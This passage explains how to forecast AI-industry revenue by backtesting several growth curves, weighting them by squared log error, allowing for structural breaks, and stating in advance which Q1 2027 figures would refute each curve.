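| Curve | Q1 2026, actual $4.7 billion | Q2 2026, actual $11.6 billion | Q3 2026, actual $17.0 billion | Typical miss |
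|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-exponential, p = 0.8 | $3.7 billion | $4.8 billion | $11.2 billion | 1.8x |
| Exponential, p = 1 | $5.1 billion | $6.6 billion | $16.9 billion | 1.4x |
| Hyperbola, p = 1.2 | $9.3 billion | $12.0 billion | $42.5 billion | 1.9x |
| Latest growth continues | $4.3 billion | $4.5 billion | $25.3 billion | 1.8x |

The typical miss is calculated from squared log errors. Every curve must be tested over the same horizon, because a curve that does well over one quarter may fail over four. The exponential did best here, but the hyperbola came closest in the second quarter of 2026. A forecaster who ran the test only once, in July, would have chosen the hyperbola and then missed the next figure by a factor of 2.5.

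Three tests are too few to pick a winner, so it is better to mix the curves. One reasonable weight is

w ∝ exp(−S/(4s²))

where S is a curve's sum of squared log errors and s is the typical log error across all the curves, here 0.56. The usual formula for independent errors has a 2 in place of the 4. The larger number makes the weights more equal, because successive two-quarter forecasts overlap and share some of their errors. The exponential gets about 40% and each of the others about 20%.

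For the first quarter of 2027, the exponential gives $61 billion, the hyperbola $239 billion, and the other two about $37 billion each. The hyperbola requires revenue to grow 14-fold in six months, while the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 1.8-fold. Nothing in the mechanism could make up that difference so quickly, so the forecaster should cut the hyperbola's weight to nearly zero at this horizon. Scaling up the remaining weights and spreading each forecast by the typical error gives a median of about $47 billion, with an 80% interval from $22 billion to $103 billion. October's run rate was already worth $20 billion a quarter, so the bottom of the interval corresponds to almost no growth.

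That interval allows for breaks because one of the test forecasts ran into the burst of early 2026. Longer forecasts rarely have enough tests behind them, so the forecaster has to add breaks. Frontier training compute has had about one break in the 16 years since 2010, a slowdown in growth from 6.9x to 4.2x a year. At that frequency, the chance of another within three years is a little under 20%. A break of the same size halfway through those three years would raise or lower the final level by a factor of about 2.1. A simple way to include breaks is to simulate many futures, insert a break in about a fifth of them, and read the interval from the results. The simulations should include upward as well as downward breaks, because analysts have repeatedly underestimated capital expenditure.

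The last step, before the new figure arrives, is to write down what would count against each curve. A forecaster might drop a curve if revenue falls outside the curve's 90% range, which here runs from 0.4 to 2.5 times its forecast.

| Curve | Revenue in Q1 2027 that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Sub-exponential, p = 0.8 | below $15 billion or above $92 billion |
| Exponential, p = 1 | below $24 billion or above $151 billion |
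| Hyperbola, p = 1.2 | below $96 billion or above $595 billion |
| Latest growth continues | below $15 billion or above $91 billion |

Revenue near the median of $47 billion would rule out only the hyperbola, so the forecaster should keep the other three curves and set a later test for them. A series rules out a logistic curve when it clearly passes the curve's ceiling, as METR's time horizons did in 2026. Supporters of a kinked exponential should say in advance how many more breaks they would accept, because a curve that may bend again at any time can fit any outcome.
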